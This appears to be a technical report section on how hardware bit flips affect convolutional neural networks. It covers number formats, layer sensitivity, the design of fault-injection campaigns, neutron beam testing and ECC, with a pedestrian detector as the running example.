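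Reuse explains much of the contrast. A latch in an arithmetic unit is a tiny store that holds a number between two operations, so an accelerator reads a wrong value there only once. It may read a wrong value in a buffer many times before replacing it. In the small layer described earlier, one wrong product affects one activation, while one wrong weight can affect 1,024. Li and colleagues found that some buffers in Eyeriss, an accelerator built to reuse data heavily, could raise the overall failure rate more than a hundredfold. Buffer size also contributes, since a larger memory takes more hits.

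A network can tolerate only some arithmetic errors. *Special Session: Reliability Analysis for ML/AI Hardware* (2021) examined defects in the circuits that multiply and add. Defects in the logic for high-order bits could harm accuracy, and defects in the low-order logic were acceptable only if they affected a limited share of the units. A defective multiplier repeats its error on every image, so it behaves more like a corrupted weight than a transient fault. Results for transient faults therefore don't show that a network can run on damaged arithmetic units.

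### Are quantized networks safer?

Published results point in both directions, and a good part of the disagreement comes from what each study holds constant.

The case for quantization rests on bounded errors. A flip of bit *k* changes an integer by 2^k. If every bit flips independently with a small probability *p*, Bacellar and colleagues' formula for the expected squared error of a *B*-bit integer weight comes to roughly

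p × (4^B − 1) / 3

measured in squared steps. For INT8 this is 21,845 × *p*, and the leftmost bit alone accounts for three quarters of it. In floating point, one exponent flip can produce an error larger than everything else in the network combined. Their analysis therefore ranks floating point as the least resilient format, integers above it, and binary weights, which can only be −1 or +1, at the top.

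The formula gives a smaller error for formats with fewer bits because it measures error in steps, and a 4-bit format that covers the same range as an 8-bit one needs steps 16 times as large. Converted to real values, the expected squared error per weight is almost the same in both, about *p* × R²/3 for a range of width R. The 4-bit weight has half as many bits that can flip, but each flip adds about twice as much squared error on average. Flipping the same fraction of bits in both networks should therefore produce little difference from this effect, while flipping the same number of bits should make the 4-bit network look worse.

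The range a number format covers makes a far greater difference. Li and colleagues compared two 32-bit fixed-point formats, which store fractions at a constant resolution. One reserves 21 bits for the whole-number part and can represent values up to about two million, while the other reserves five and stops at 32. In AlexNet, a fault changed the top class in 7.19% of cases with the wide format, about 0.03% with the narrow one, and 0.38% with FP32. Faults in fixed-point numbers therefore changed the top class about 19 times as often as faults in FP32, or less than a tenth as often, depending on how much unused range a flipped bit could reach.

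The toy network shows the same effect. With steps of 0.01, flipping any of three bits in the INT8 cyclist weight changes the output from "pedestrian" to "cyclist". But the largest weight in that layer is only 0.15, so most of the range up to 1.27 is unused. With a step that maps 0.15 to 127, the cyclist weight of 0.05 becomes 42, and no single bit flip in it changes the class. In FP32, two of the weight's 32 bits change the class when flipped.

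Designers can narrow the range further by capping the largest weights. *LEAN* (2026) sets the scale of 3- to 6-bit weights by the 99th percentile of their magnitudes instead of the maximum, which makes the change from each flip two to four times smaller. But the smaller scales, together with a change in how the method ranks weights for protection, lower fault-free accuracy on ImageNet by about five percentage points.

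Integer weights also withstood faults better than floating-point weights in physical tests. In *The Weight of a Bit*, Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026) fired electromagnetic pulses at a memory chip holding the weights of four image classifiers. Each pulse corrupted about 6% to 7.5% of the bits in a 4 MB block, so the results apply to massive damage, not single flips. FP32 networks did no better than guessing, wherever the block was, and on average 1.3% of the FP32 weights in a block turned into "not a number". An INT8 version of VGG-11, a network with very large fully connected layers, kept 68% accuracy when the block came from the middle of the network, almost the same as without faults, but only 0.15% when it came from the front.

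*Edge AI Trustworthiness* reports a net accuracy loss of only 0.06% from bit flips in its integer version of LeNet. The loss was this small partly because some flips corrected images that the intact network had misclassified, which offset almost 40% of the new errors. The new errors alone would have reduced accuracy by about 0.1%. This figure is more relevant to a safety requirement, because recognizing one pedestrian by luck doesn't compensate for missing another.

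Quantized networks may be more vulnerable to bit flips because they often have less redundancy. Engineers who quantize a network usually also prune weights that contribute little, and may make the remaining weights share a small set of values. In *Reliability Analysis of Compressed CNNs*, Ribes, Malek and colleagues combined all three methods to shrink networks by a factor of up to 86.3. They set more than 87% of the weights to zero and replaced the remaining weights in each layer with references to a table of at most 128 values. A random single-bit fault in such a network could reduce accuracy by up to 13.56%.

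The table creates a weakness that plain integers don't have. If 12,800 remaining weights share 128 values, one flipped bit in a table entry changes 100 weights on average. Ribes and colleagues cite Li's group as evidence that quantized parameters are more sensitive than floating-point ones, but the two fixed-point formats above show that sensitivity doesn't depend on the number of bits alone. Ribes and colleagues' own result is better evidence about pruning and sharing. Breier and colleagues summarize a 2025 study by Guillemé and colleagues, which likewise found that 8-bit networks became more sensitive to flips as pruning removed more weights.

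Even in an ordinary INT8 network, the weights in each layer or channel share a scale, which converts the integers back into real values, and often an offset called the zero-point. A flip in the scale changes every weight that depends on it. Such flips are rare because the shared numbers take up little memory. In a layer with 10,000 INT8 weights, a 32-bit scale and an 8-bit zero-point, they occupy 40 of 80,040 bits, so about one random flip in 2,000 would hit them. But the scale is usually a floating-point number, so a flip in its exponent can change it by a very large factor, a problem that integers avoid.

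Network size also matters. *In-Place Zero-Space Memory Protection for CNN* (2019) flipped one bit in 10,000 across the weights of three classifiers. Accuracy fell by less than 2% in VGG16 (138 million weights), less than 8% in ResNet18 (12 million), and less than 16% in SqueezeNet (1.2 million). With 8-bit weights, that rate flips about 110,000 bits in VGG16 and fewer than 1,000 in SqueezeNet, so VGG16 lost less accuracy despite having over a hundred times as many flips.

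Whether binary networks withstand bit flips better than other networks depends on the measure. Bacellar and colleagues rank them as the most resilient because no flip can produce an extreme value. But every flip reverses a weight completely, and *A Survey on Impact of Transient Faults on BNN Inference Accelerators* (2020) concludes that using one bit for weights and activations "drastically increases the negative effect of soft errors". In a radiation study by Libano and colleagues, described by Breier and colleagues, a small binary network produced 39% fewer wrong outputs than a full-precision version, but the share of those that were critical was 12% larger. These figures imply about 32% fewer critical failures in total (0.61 × 1.12 ≈ 0.68).

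Bounded values do not guarantee that a network can withstand several flips at once. Breier and colleagues cite an attack by Rakin and colleagues in which about 13 chosen flips reduced the accuracy of integer networks to almost zero. Random faults are very unlikely to produce such a combination, so a network's tolerance of random flips is weak evidence that it can withstand deliberate ones.

### Which layers are most sensitive

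Studies disagree here even when they use nearly the same network:

| Study | Network | Location of the faults | Most sensitive part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neggaz and colleagues | LeNet | Stored parameters | Fully connected layers |
| Li and colleagues | AlexNet, CaffeNet, ConvNet | Arithmetic units | Fully connected layers |
| Malekzadeh and colleagues | LeNet-5 | FP32 weights | Convolutional layers |
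| Ruospo and colleagues | LeNet-like network | FP32 weights, permanent faults | Convolutional layers |
| Ruospo and colleagues | Tiny YOLO | FP32 weights, permanent faults | First layer |
| Yan and colleagues | ResNet-56 | Sign bits, worst case | First layer |

Malekzadeh and colleagues describe Neggaz's result for LeNet and the explanation that an error in a fully connected layer goes straight towards the output, whereas max pooling follows the convolutional layers and may mask an abnormal value. Li and colleagues add that a fully connected layer spreads an error to all its outputs. The argument for the opposite result is that an error in an early layer can grow through more layers and damages the features that all later layers depend on. Both mechanisms are real, and which one dominates can depend on the size of the errors, because max pooling masks small values, while an exponent flip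 in a weight tends to matter when it produces a huge one.

Comparisons between layers also depend on how flips are counted. Malekzadeh and colleagues flipped the same number of bits in each layer of their LeNet-5, but the layers differ greatly in size. Of about 132,000 weights, the first convolutional layer has 500 and the first fully connected layer has 96,000. Twenty flips therefore hit up to 4% of the weights in that convolutional layer and 0.02% in the fully connected one. If particles strike the memory at random, however, only about one flip in 265 lands in the first convolutional layer, while nearly three in four land in the first fully connected layer. A layer can therefore be the most sensitive per flip and still contribute few of the failures. To compare layers, an assessor has to multiply the damage per flip by the number of bits exposed.

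The same caution applies to the pulse experiments of Breier and colleagues, where faults at the front of a network did the most damage. In VGG-11, a 4 MB block at the front covers all of the first three convolutional layers. A block in the middle covers only about 4% of a 98 MB fully connected layer, and the pulse changed roughly 0.6% of that layer's weights.

Some of the contradictions may also be noise. According to *Edge AI Trustworthiness*, several studies of LeNet used only a few dozen test images, in one case 26. Ruospo and colleagues used seven images for Tiny YOLO and found that the choice of image can affect the results. On a crowded scene with several horses, the share of unsafe faults in the first layer was 10% higher, and a faulty network detected a single sheep. This is a reason to test a pedestrian detector on busy streets as well as on clear views of one person.

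Engineers therefore can't safely apply one network's ranking of layers to another. Ruospo and colleagues conclude that each network needs its own analysis and that even an update to its weights could change the result. A manufacturer that retrains its pedestrian detector can't assume that its earlier bit-flip results still hold, even if the architecture and the chip are the same.

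## Planning and running a fault-injection campaign

Fault injection is the usual way to measure how bit flips affect a particular network, number format and chip. A program corrupts a value, runs the network, compares the output with that of an undisturbed run (the golden output), restores the value and starts again. A campaign consists of thousands or millions of such runs, and choices the assessor makes beforehand can change the result by a factor of ten.

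### Choosing the fault

In *Hardware faults that matter* (2022), Qutub, Geissler and colleagues model a transient fault as a bit flip that lasts for one image, and a permanent fault as a bit stuck at 0 or 1 across many images. A bit flip in a stored weight falls between the two, since it lasts until the weight is reloaded.

The requirement for the example pedestrian detector limits misses lasting half a second, or 15 frames, so this campaign should concentrate on persistent faults and use video. Qutub and colleagues ran a detector with one bit stuck at 1 on 126 consecutive street images. In the worst cases, ghost objects covered about 83% of the image, and about 64% of correct detections disappeared.

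The chip determines which values are exposed. Many memories have an error-correcting code (ECC), extra stored bits that let the memory repair a single flipped bit. For this reason, Bolchini, Cassano and colleagues (2022), in *Fast and Accurate Error Simulation for CNNs against Soft Errors*, inject faults only into registers in their GPU campaigns and leave out memories and caches. On a chip without ECC, the stored weights are the obvious target. Qutub and colleagues cite a study in which activations were 50 times more resilient than weights, while Ahmadilivani, Raik and colleagues (2024), in *DeepVigor+*, found activations more vulnerable per fault. Because published results differ, it is safer to test both and report them separately.

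Half of the possible stuck-at faults in weights have no effect. Each stored bit is already 0 or 1, so sticking it at its current value changes nothing, while sticking it at the other value has the same effect as a lasting flip. If 1% of all stuck-at faults are critical, the critical rate for lasting flips is therefore 2%.

Flips can also accumulate in a device that loads its weights once and then runs for months, such as a satellite. In *SPINE*, Guimarães, Kersz and colleagues (2026) test for this by adding one flip at a time to a layer and running the whole dataset after each. When an output changes, they record the combination of flips, reload the clean weights and start again. They repeat this until each layer has produced 100 wrong outputs.

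### Choosing the level

A software-level tool changes numbers inside a framework such as PyTorch. An instruction-level tool changes register values while the compiled program runs on the real processor. Lower-level tools simulate the chip itself, either at register-transfer level (RTL), which describes what every register holds at each clock tick, or gate by gate.

The main advantage of injecting faults in software is speed. *Pros and Cons of Fault Injection Approaches* (Ruospo, Matana Luza et al., 2021) mentions a seven-layer CNN that needed about 25 minutes to process one image in a hardware-level simulation. *ENFOR-SA* (Tonetto, Traiola et al., 2026) avoids most of this simulation time for systolic arrays, which are grids of multiply-and-add units that pass numbers to their neighbours. The tool splits the matrix multiplication into blocks that fit the grid, simulates only the block with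 the fault at RTL, and runs the rest of the network in PyTorch.

The table combines their timings with a slowdown that Bolchini and colleagues cite for SASSIFI and the resources used by a gate-level campaign at NVIDIA. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the NVIDIA campaign.

| Level | Tools | Where it can inject | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | PyTorchFI, TensorFI, MRFI | Weights and layer outputs | 9.55 hours for an average campaign |
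| Instruction | NVBitFI, SASSIFI, LLTFI | Registers visible to the program | About 5 times normal running time with SASSIFI |
| RTL, faulty block only | ENFOR-SA | All registers and control signals inside the grid's units | 6% more than software |
| RTL, whole chip | Verilator simulation of the full design | Any register in the design | 76 minutes for one layer of ResNet50 and one image |
| Gate | Commercial simulators | Individual logic gates | Over 3 million simulator hours for 63 small programs |

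Software-level injection reproduces flips in stored weights well, because overwriting the number in memory has the same effect as a particle strike. It is much less reliable for faults in the arithmetic units. In the array that Tonetto and colleagues tested, a control signal determines when each unit passes its running total to the unit below. One wrong bit in that signal corrupts the unit and everything below it in the column, and PyTorch has no variable for this signal.

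Software injection can also overestimate the danger, because it leaves out masking by the hardware. Over ten networks with 8-bit integers, Tonetto and colleagues found that software faults changed the top class in 2.98% of runs and RTL faults in 0.55%. Much of the gap comes from two vision transformers, and the averages for the eight CNNs alone are 1.36% and 0.47%. Dividing the software results by a constant wouldn't correct them, because the gap differs between networks. Software faults changed the top class in 0.97% of runs for both GoogLeNet and ResNet50, but RTL faults did so in 0.61% of runs for GoogLeNet and 0.34% for ResNet50.

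Few manufacturers have the RTL of a chip they buy, so they have to inject faults at the instruction level instead. With SASSIFI, a tool for doing this, Bolchini and colleagues needed more than 15 minutes for a single run of the detector YOLOv3. They couldn't use it with TensorFlow at all because the two required different versions of NVIDIA's software. (NVBitFI, a later tool, doesn't need the program's source code.) They instead injected faults into one operation at a time, such as a single convolution, and catalogued the errors in its output. In one convolution, 57% of the corrupted outputs had more than one wrong value. A software tool then reproduces these error patterns in the whole network. It matched SASSIFI on about 99% of fault effects and ran six times as fast.

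Injecting faults at a lower level of abstraction doesn't necessarily give a dependable figure. Ahmadilivani, Cherezova and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Assessment of Deep Neural Networks and Accelerators Across Design Stages*, modelled the same kind of small matrix-multiplication unit in four ways, using 32-bit floating-point numbers. The share of faults that reached the unit's output was 64% in logic simulation, 5% in hardware emulation, 87% in a structural model and 33% in an abstract one. They attribute the differences to how many registers each description contains. But the two methods they recommend when accuracy matters, logic simulation and emulation, differ by a factor of twelve. A vulnerability figure is therefore of little use unless the report also gives the level and lists the registers that the campaign covered. Most software tools also simplify faults by injecting a single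 bit flip. In the NVIDIA campaign, which simulated permanent defects, single-bit flips made up less than 40% of the bit-flip corruptions.

### Injecting into the version that will ship

The assessor should quantize and prune the network before injecting faults, so that the campaign tests the version that will be deployed. Fault-injection tools best support the FP32 network that comes out of training, but if the product runs an INT8 version, many of the FP32 results will be about exponent bits that the INT8 weights don't have, and the campaign will miss faults in the quantization scales and zero-points.

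Guimarães and colleagues flip bits in the compiled program on a small microcontroller, where memory layout also matters. Each byte can hold one 4-bit weight, with half the byte unused, or two weights packed together. Networks with packed weights failed after fewer flips, because nearly every flip hit a bit that carried information. They conclude that packing degrades reliability, which is true per flip, but unpacked weights take up twice as much memory and so collect twice as many flips. If the unused bits were harmless, both layouts would fail equally often per hour.

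They also found that most silent corruptions came from low-order bits, which is harder to explain because flips in high-order bits change a weight far more. Flips in the sign bit of the 8-bit weights rarely corrupted an output silently and tended to crash the program instead. The networks were tiny (at most 3,744 weights), so this may not hold for larger ones. Still, a campaign in PyTorch would hardly have predicted the crashes.

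### Deciding what counts as a failure

Many studies report the average loss of accuracy, which can hide the faults a safety assessor is looking for. Suppose a classifier is 92% accurate, and 995 of 1,000 injected faults have no effect while the other five reduce it to guessing among ten classes. The average loss is only 0.41 percentage points, even though one fault in 200 makes the classifier useless. The campaign should report the share of critical faults and the worst cases, and give the average in a footnote, if at all.

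To see whether a fault changed a classifier's top class, the assessor should compare that class with the golden output rather than the correct label. Otherwise, an image that the intact network already misclassified would be counted as a hardware-induced error.

Detectors are harder to evaluate. Their standard benchmark score, average precision, ranks all detections in the dataset by confidence and measures how precision falls as recall rises. Qutub and colleagues simulated the effect of adding false objects, or ghosts. Large numbers of low-confidence ghosts hardly changed the score because they ranked last, while a few high-confidence ones lowered it considerably. The score also doesn't reflect how ghosts are distributed across images. A hundred ghosts in one image can count the same as one ghost in each of a hundred images, although the first ruins a single frame and the second could disturb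 more than three seconds of driving.

An alternative metric, IVMOD, counts the images affected by faults. An image counts as silently corrupted if the fault changes its number of false positives or missed objects. A separate rate covers images where the fault produces infinity or "not a number", which software can detect. In an example from *Global Clipper* (2024), faults disturb 30 of 100 images, so the vulnerability is 30%.

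IVMOD is still only an indirect measure of the hazard. It counts a false detection in the sky as much as a missed pedestrian, and if a fault hides one pedestrian and reveals another, both totals stay the same and the image counts as undisturbed. Bolchini and colleagues suggest asking whether the rest of the system can still do its job with the corrupted output. A robot arm may still be able to grasp an object if the box is slightly shifted, but not if the box is missing. For the example car, the assessor can count the faults that cause what the requirement defines as a miss.

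### Choosing the images

Some published campaigns used only seven or 26 images. Injecting many faults doesn't make up for this, because even 16,000 faults tested on seven images only show how the network behaves on those seven inputs.

The number of images needed depends on what the assessor wants to know. *DeepVigor+* reports almost the same overall vulnerability for eight different batches of 100 images, and a difference of less than 0.05% between batches of 20 and 200. A modest random sample therefore seems enough to estimate average vulnerability over ordinary images.

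A failure rate averaged over ordinary images is a poor guide to the rate on difficult ones. Ahmadilivani, Cherezova and colleagues ranked images by certainty, measured as the gap between the two highest class probabilities. In software simulations, faults changed the result in 51% of runs on the least certain images and 1.5% on the most certain. Under a neutron beam, the uncertain images produced 7.79 times as many critical failures as randomly chosen ones. The study tested vision transformers, and each beam test used only 32 images, but a small gap is easier to reverse in any classifier. In the toy network, "pedestrian" scores 4.0 and "cyclist" 2.0, so an error has to change the difference between them by more than 2 to reverse their order. If the scores were 4.0 and 3.9, a change of just over 0.1 would be enough.

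For a pedestrian detector, the uncertain images are likely to be those of people who are half hidden or badly lit. The assessor should test a set of these separately, because mixing them into the random sample would inflate the average unless the assessor weights them by how often such scenes occur in use.

### How many faults to inject

Testing every possible fault is rarely feasible, so most campaigns draw a random sample. The standard formula for its size is

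n = N / (1 + e²(N − 1) / (t² p(1 − p)))

where N is the number of possible faults, e is the margin of error, t depends on the confidence level (2.58 for 99%), and p is the expected share of critical faults. If p is unknown, 0.5 is the cautious choice because it gives the largest sample.

Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, apply the formula to ResNet-20, a small classifier. It has 268,346 weights of 32 bits, and each bit can be stuck at 0 or at 1, so there are 17,174,144 possible faults. For a margin of one percentage point at 99% confidence:

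```
t² p(1 − p)  =  2.58² × 0.25          =  1.6641
e² (N − 1)   =  0.0001 × 17,174,143   =  1,717.4
n            =  17,174,144 / (1 + 1,717.4 / 1.6641)  ≈  16,625
```

The size of the network hardly affects the number of injections needed. MobileNetV2 has eight times as many possible faults as ResNet-20 but needs 16,639 injections, only 14 more, and no network would need more than 16,641 at the same margin of error. Reducing the margin to a tenth of a percentage point has a much larger effect, raising the sample for ResNet-20 to about 1.5 million injections.

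One point is a coarse margin for a rare event. All the RTL failure rates that Tonetto and colleagues measured lie between 0.11% and 1.00%, so a margin of one point around any of them would include zero. The real margin is usually better than planned, because p turns out to be far below 0.5. If 0.3% of the 16,625 faults are critical, the margin is about 0.11 points. Guimarães and colleagues solve the formula for e to find the margin that a finished campaign achieved, and any assessor can do the same. (With accumulated flips they couldn't estimate p, so they kept 0.5.)

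### Finding the weak layers and bits

The 16,625 injections give one number for the whole network, so they can't show which layer or bit needs protection. Ruospo and colleagues explain this by the formula's assumptions: every injection has two possible outcomes, the injections are independent, their number is fixed, and each has the same probability of being critical. The last assumption holds for faults drawn at random from the whole network. It fails when the assessor compares layers or bits, because a flip in a top exponent bit is far more dangerous than one in the last bit of the mantissa.

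In practice, the sample becomes too thin in small layers. The first layer of ResNet-20 has 432 weights and receives about 27 of the 16,625 faults. A sample of 27 has a margin of error of up to 25 percentage points. It also averages less than one fault per bit position, so the campaign may never inject a fault into the top exponent bit in that layer.

The remedy is to apply the formula separately to each group that the assessor wants to compare:

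| Groups | Injections | Share of all faults | Average margin per layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole network | 16,625 | 0.1% | 1.57 points |
| 20 layers | 307,650 | 1.8% | 0.19 points |
| 640 combinations of layer and bit | 4,885,760 | 28% | 0.06 points |
| The same 640, using the weight distribution | 207,837 | 1.2% | 0.08 points |

The third plan requires so many injections because sampling does little to reduce the number in small groups. In the first layer, each bit position has 864 possible faults, and the formula requires a sample of 821.

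The last plan needs fewer injections because it gives each bit position its own p. Ruospo and colleagues calculate how far flipping each bit moves the weights on average, given how often that bit is 0 or 1, and scale the result to a p between 0 and 0.5. Flipping a bit at the end of the mantissa hardly changes a weight, so the p for those bits is close to zero. With a p of 0.01, even a very large group needs only 659 injections instead of 16,641.

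This p is a guess based on the size of the change, and if a bit is more dangerous than its p implies, the real margin will be wider than planned. Ruospo and colleagues therefore checked their sampled estimates against an exhaustive campaign, in which they injected all 17 million faults into ResNet-20 and ran the 10,000 test images for each. This took about 37 days. The estimates from the smallest layer-and-bit plan were close to the exhaustive result, with an error below one point. At the same speed, that plan's 207,837 injections would take about eleven hours.

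### Grouping values before sampling

Even within one layer and one bit position, the effect of a flip depends on the original value. Flipping the top exponent bit of an FP32 activation turns 0.05 into 1.7 × 10³⁷, 3 into practically zero, and exactly 0, which is common after ReLU, into 2. A sampling plan that ignores these differences uses many injections on values where the outcome is nearly certain.

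Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFI*, use this for a more economical plan, which has five steps:

1. Run the intact network and record how often each value occurs in each layer. (For faults in weights, the stored weights provide this directly.)
2. For each layer and bit, split the range of values into intervals within which a flip changes the value by a similar amount. A regression tree, a simple program that looks for the best places to cut, does this without running any faults. Each interval gets a risk score r between 0 and 1, which rises with the size of the change.
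3. Calculate W, the share of values that fall into each interval.
4. Distribute the injections in proportion to W × √(r(1 − r)). Common intervals get more, and so do those with a risk near 0.5, where the outcome is hardest to predict.
5. Measure the failure rate in each interval and add up the rates, each multiplied by its W.

In an invented example, half the activations in a layer are zero with a risk of 0.05, 45% lie between 0 and 2 with a risk of 0.9, and 5% are larger with a risk of 0.5. The three intervals then receive about 41%, 50% and 9% of the injections. If the measured failure rates are 0%, 20% and 2%, the estimate for the layer and bit is 0.45 × 20% + 0.05 × 2% = 9.1%. Counting failures among all injections would give 10.2%, because the dangerous interval by design receives 50% of the injections but holds only 45% of the activations.

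Bires and colleagues tested TreeFI on ResNet8, a network small enough for exhaustive injection into its activations. TreeFI needed 34,934 injections and 28 minutes, while an earlier method that sets p by layer and bit needed 740,354 injections and more than seven hours. TreeFI's errors stayed within the one-point target and were smaller than the earlier method's in the most vulnerable layers and bits. Across five networks, TreeFI reduced the number of activation faults injected by a factor of 45 on average and 72 at best.

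The reduction for weights was smaller, about 11-fold on average over three networks, because weights vary less. It was measured only against other sampling methods, not against exhaustive injection. Bires and colleagues also tried 88 combinations of settings on ResNet8, and 28 missed the one-point target for at least one layer and bit. Most of those 28 divided safe from risky values too sharply.

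The discussion so far concerns single bit flips in FP32. Bires and colleagues expect the method to extend to quantized networks but haven't tested this. The gain there may well be small. Flipping a given bit in an INT8 number always changes the value by the same number of steps, and only the direction depends on the original value, so there is little left to group.

### Calculating the threshold instead

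*DeepVigor+* replaces most injections with a calculation of how large an error in a given activation or filter output must be to change the network's answer.

In the toy network, for example, the pooled value is 24, and "pedestrian" has the highest score as long as this value stays above 9. An error of −15 or below therefore changes the class. The five possible single-bit flips in the value's binary form, 11000, change it by −16, −8, +4, +2 and +1. Only the −16 change crosses the threshold, so the vulnerability is one in five. Comparing each change with the threshold gives this result without running the network for each flip.

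In a real network, the tool first works out which errors single bit flips can cause at a chosen point, rounding them to powers of two between 2⁻¹⁰ and 2¹⁰. It then runs the network with trial errors at that point to find the smallest positive and negative errors that change the class. The point's vulnerability is the share of possible errors beyond those limits. To save more time, the tool examines only a random 10% of the channels in each layer and a few activations or weights in each.

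This takes 9 to 46 minutes for each of six CNNs on one NVIDIA A100 GPU, with 15 to 27 times fewer simulations than the smallest plan of Ruospo and colleagues. The full version of the method differed from exhaustive injection into 15% of the channels by 0.82 to 0.98 points on average.

That meets the usual one-point target, but the total vulnerabilities it reports for the six networks range only from 1.19% to 2.76%. Random errors in single channels should partly cancel in such a total, but the method also counts every very large error as critical when some are harmless, and that systematic error wouldn't cancel. So the tool is better suited to finding weak layers than to providing a failure rate for a safety case. It is fast enough to rerun after every retraining, but so far it works only for FP32 classifiers. A team with an INT8 pedestrian detector would have to extend the method or inject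 faults instead.

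## Checking simulated faults and protections against real hardware

A fault-injection campaign estimates the share of faults that change the network's decision, but not how often faults occur, and it covers only the kinds of fault the assessor chose to inject. To test a real chip, engineers run the network on it while exposing it to a neutron beam. Such neutrons, which cosmic rays produce in the atmosphere, are a major cause of soft errors at ground level.

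### From counted errors to a failure rate

At sea level, about 13 neutrons pass through each square centimetre per hour. The beam at ChipIR, a facility in England, has a similar mix of energies but delivers about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second, nearly a billion times as many. The conversion back to natural conditions is short:

failures per hour = (errors / fluence) × 13

The fluence is the total number of neutrons that hit each square centimetre during the test. Suppose a chip makes 50 errors at a fluence of 10¹¹. Dividing the errors by the fluence gives 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ cm², called the cross-section because it acts like the size of a target. Multiplying this by 13, the number of neutrons that hit each square centimetre per hour at sea level, gives 6.5 × 10⁻⁹ errors per hour, or 6.5 FIT (failures per billion hours). The test takes about eight hours, while the same exposure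 at sea level would take almost 880,000 years.

Because the error count varies by chance, 50 errors give a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 8.6 FIT. If only ten of those errors changed the network's decision, the critical error rate is 1.3 FIT, with an interval of 0.6 to 2.4. The flux of 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour applies only at sea level, so an estimate for an aircraft needs a higher value.

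Few absolute FIT rates for CNNs are public. *FT-CNN* (Zhao, Di and colleagues, 2020) cites a neutron test in which the detector YOLO produced up to 38 FIT of silent data corruptions on NVIDIA's K40 and 96 on its Tegra X1, and concludes that both chips fail ISO 26262. But these figures include harmless corruptions, and the standard's limit applies to hazards. If a quarter of the corruptions were critical, the rates would be 9.5 and 24 FIT. The K40 would then be just under the 10 FIT allowed for ASIL D, leaving almost none of that allowance for the camera and the power supply.

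A beam test can also measure the fault rate, which a simulated campaign does not. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (Nijsink, Endres Forlin et al., 2026) reports 492 flips in a memory of 262,144 bits at a fluence of 1.18 × 10¹¹, which comes to 54 FIT at sea level. If the pedestrian detector stored ten million INT8 weights in equally sensitive memory without ECC, flips would occur at about 16,500 FIT, or one every seven years of continuous running. If 0.3% of those flips were critical, the critical fault rate would be about 50 FIT, five times the ASIL D limit.

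This estimate leaves out faults outside the weight memory, which can matter a great deal. In two of Nijsink and colleagues' six long beam runs, accuracy suddenly collapsed. Simulations that used the measured flip rate mostly showed a gradual decline, and the researchers suspect that faults elsewhere on the chip caused the collapses. They tested a spiking network, whose units exchange pulses, so their accuracy figures don't carry over to CNNs, but a chip that runs a CNN also has control circuits outside its weight memory.

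### Object detectors in the beam

*Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues, 2022) compared beam tests with fault injection. The team ran the detectors YOLOv1 and Faster R-CNN and the classifier ResNet on a K40, and the newer detector YOLOv3 on a V100. Each network spent at least 24 hours in the beam, and errors occurred in fewer than one run in 1,000, so two independent faults were very unlikely to coincide. The team published only relative rates to protect business information.

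Crashes were more common than silent corruptions in every configuration. A crash of the example car's computer is at least as dangerous as a missed detection if the computer takes more than half a second to restart.

The team also ran matrix multiplication on its own and mapped which values in the result were wrong. One neutron usually corrupted several values, often in a line or a rectangular block. A GPU runs parallel threads in groups of 32, called warps, and a fault in the scheduler that manages them can corrupt the whole group's results. Rech (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Automotive and Aerospace Applications*, compares this to losing a bunch of pixels instead of one.

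Flipping one bit in one value can't reproduce such damage. The researchers therefore modified an injection tool to create four types of fault. It could flip one bit in an instruction's result, replace the result with a random number, or replace results throughout a warp with either random numbers or zeros. They injected 2,000 faults of each type into YOLOv3 and compared the share of critical corruptions with the beam:

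| Source of the faults | 16-bit numbers (FP16) | FP32 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutron beam | 21% | 27% |
| All four types together | about 24% | about 27% |
| Single-bit flips only | about 7% | about 3% |

Single-bit flips gave a share 3.5 times lower than the mixture in FP16 and 8.7 times lower in FP32.

The close match between the results from the mixture and the beam is weaker evidence than it looks, because the mixture contained equal numbers of each fault type and nothing suggests that a real GPU produces them in those proportions. The faults were also injected only on images that had already led to critical errors in the beam. The difference between the results from the mixture and from single-bit flips is more convincing, since both were tested on the same images.

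### Why ECC raised the share of critical errors

On the K40, where the team could switch ECC on and off, turning it on reduced silent corruptions by 21% in YOLOv1, 14% in Faster R-CNN and 22% in ResNet. But the share of these corruptions that were critical rose from 8% to 61% in YOLOv1 and from 5% to 25% in Faster R-CNN.

ECC can raise the share of errors that are critical without raising the rate of critical errors. It corrects bit flips in registers, caches and shared memory, which often corrupt a single value or a line of values that the network can tolerate. It doesn't correct faults in the scheduler or the arithmetic units, which are more likely to corrupt a whole block. Because ECC removes mostly harmless errors, fewer errors remain, but a larger share of them are critical.

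How much smaller the total gets is unclear, because the published figures conflict. Rech writes that YOLO had about ten times as many silent corruptions without ECC as with it. The table starts from 100 corruptions with ECC off:

| YOLOv1 | All silent corruptions | Critical share | Critical corruptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ECC off | 100 | 8% | 8 |
| ECC on, 21% fewer corruptions | 79 | 61% | 48 |
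| ECC on, a tenth as many corruptions | 10 | 61% | 6 |

If the 21% figure is right, switching on ECC would make critical errors six times as frequent, which is hard to believe because ECC has no obvious way of creating them. With Rech's figure, they become slightly less frequent, which fits the explanation. Either way, ECC did little to reduce critical errors in YOLOv1. An assessor should ask a supplier for the number of critical errors per unit of fluence with ECC on and off, because a percentage of all errors doesn't show whether ECC makes critical errors less frequent.

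ECC also raised the crash rate by up to 30%. When it finds two flipped bits in one word, it can't repair them and stops the program.

### Defects traced gate by gate

A gate-level simulation can follow an error from its source, whereas a beam test shows only the wrong output. The campaign that Tung and colleagues ran on an NVIDIA data-centre GPU produced about 25,000 cases of silent corruption, with 600 million wrong values in total. Of those values, 50.7% had turned into zero, 48.3% were ordinary-looking numbers with flipped bits, and 1% were infinite or "not a number". Fewer than half of the ordinary-looking numbers had a single flipped bit, whereas earlier work on ordinary processors (CPUs) had put that share at 72% to 98%.

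Exponent bits flipped least often and low-order mantissa bits most often, which Tung and colleagues attribute to the simpler circuits for exponents. A fault-injection campaign that flips all 32 bits of an FP32 number equally often will therefore inject too many exponent flips, which are the most destructive, and so overstate the harm. It will also miss faults that damage many values at once, which understates the harm. An assessor can't assume that these two errors cancel.

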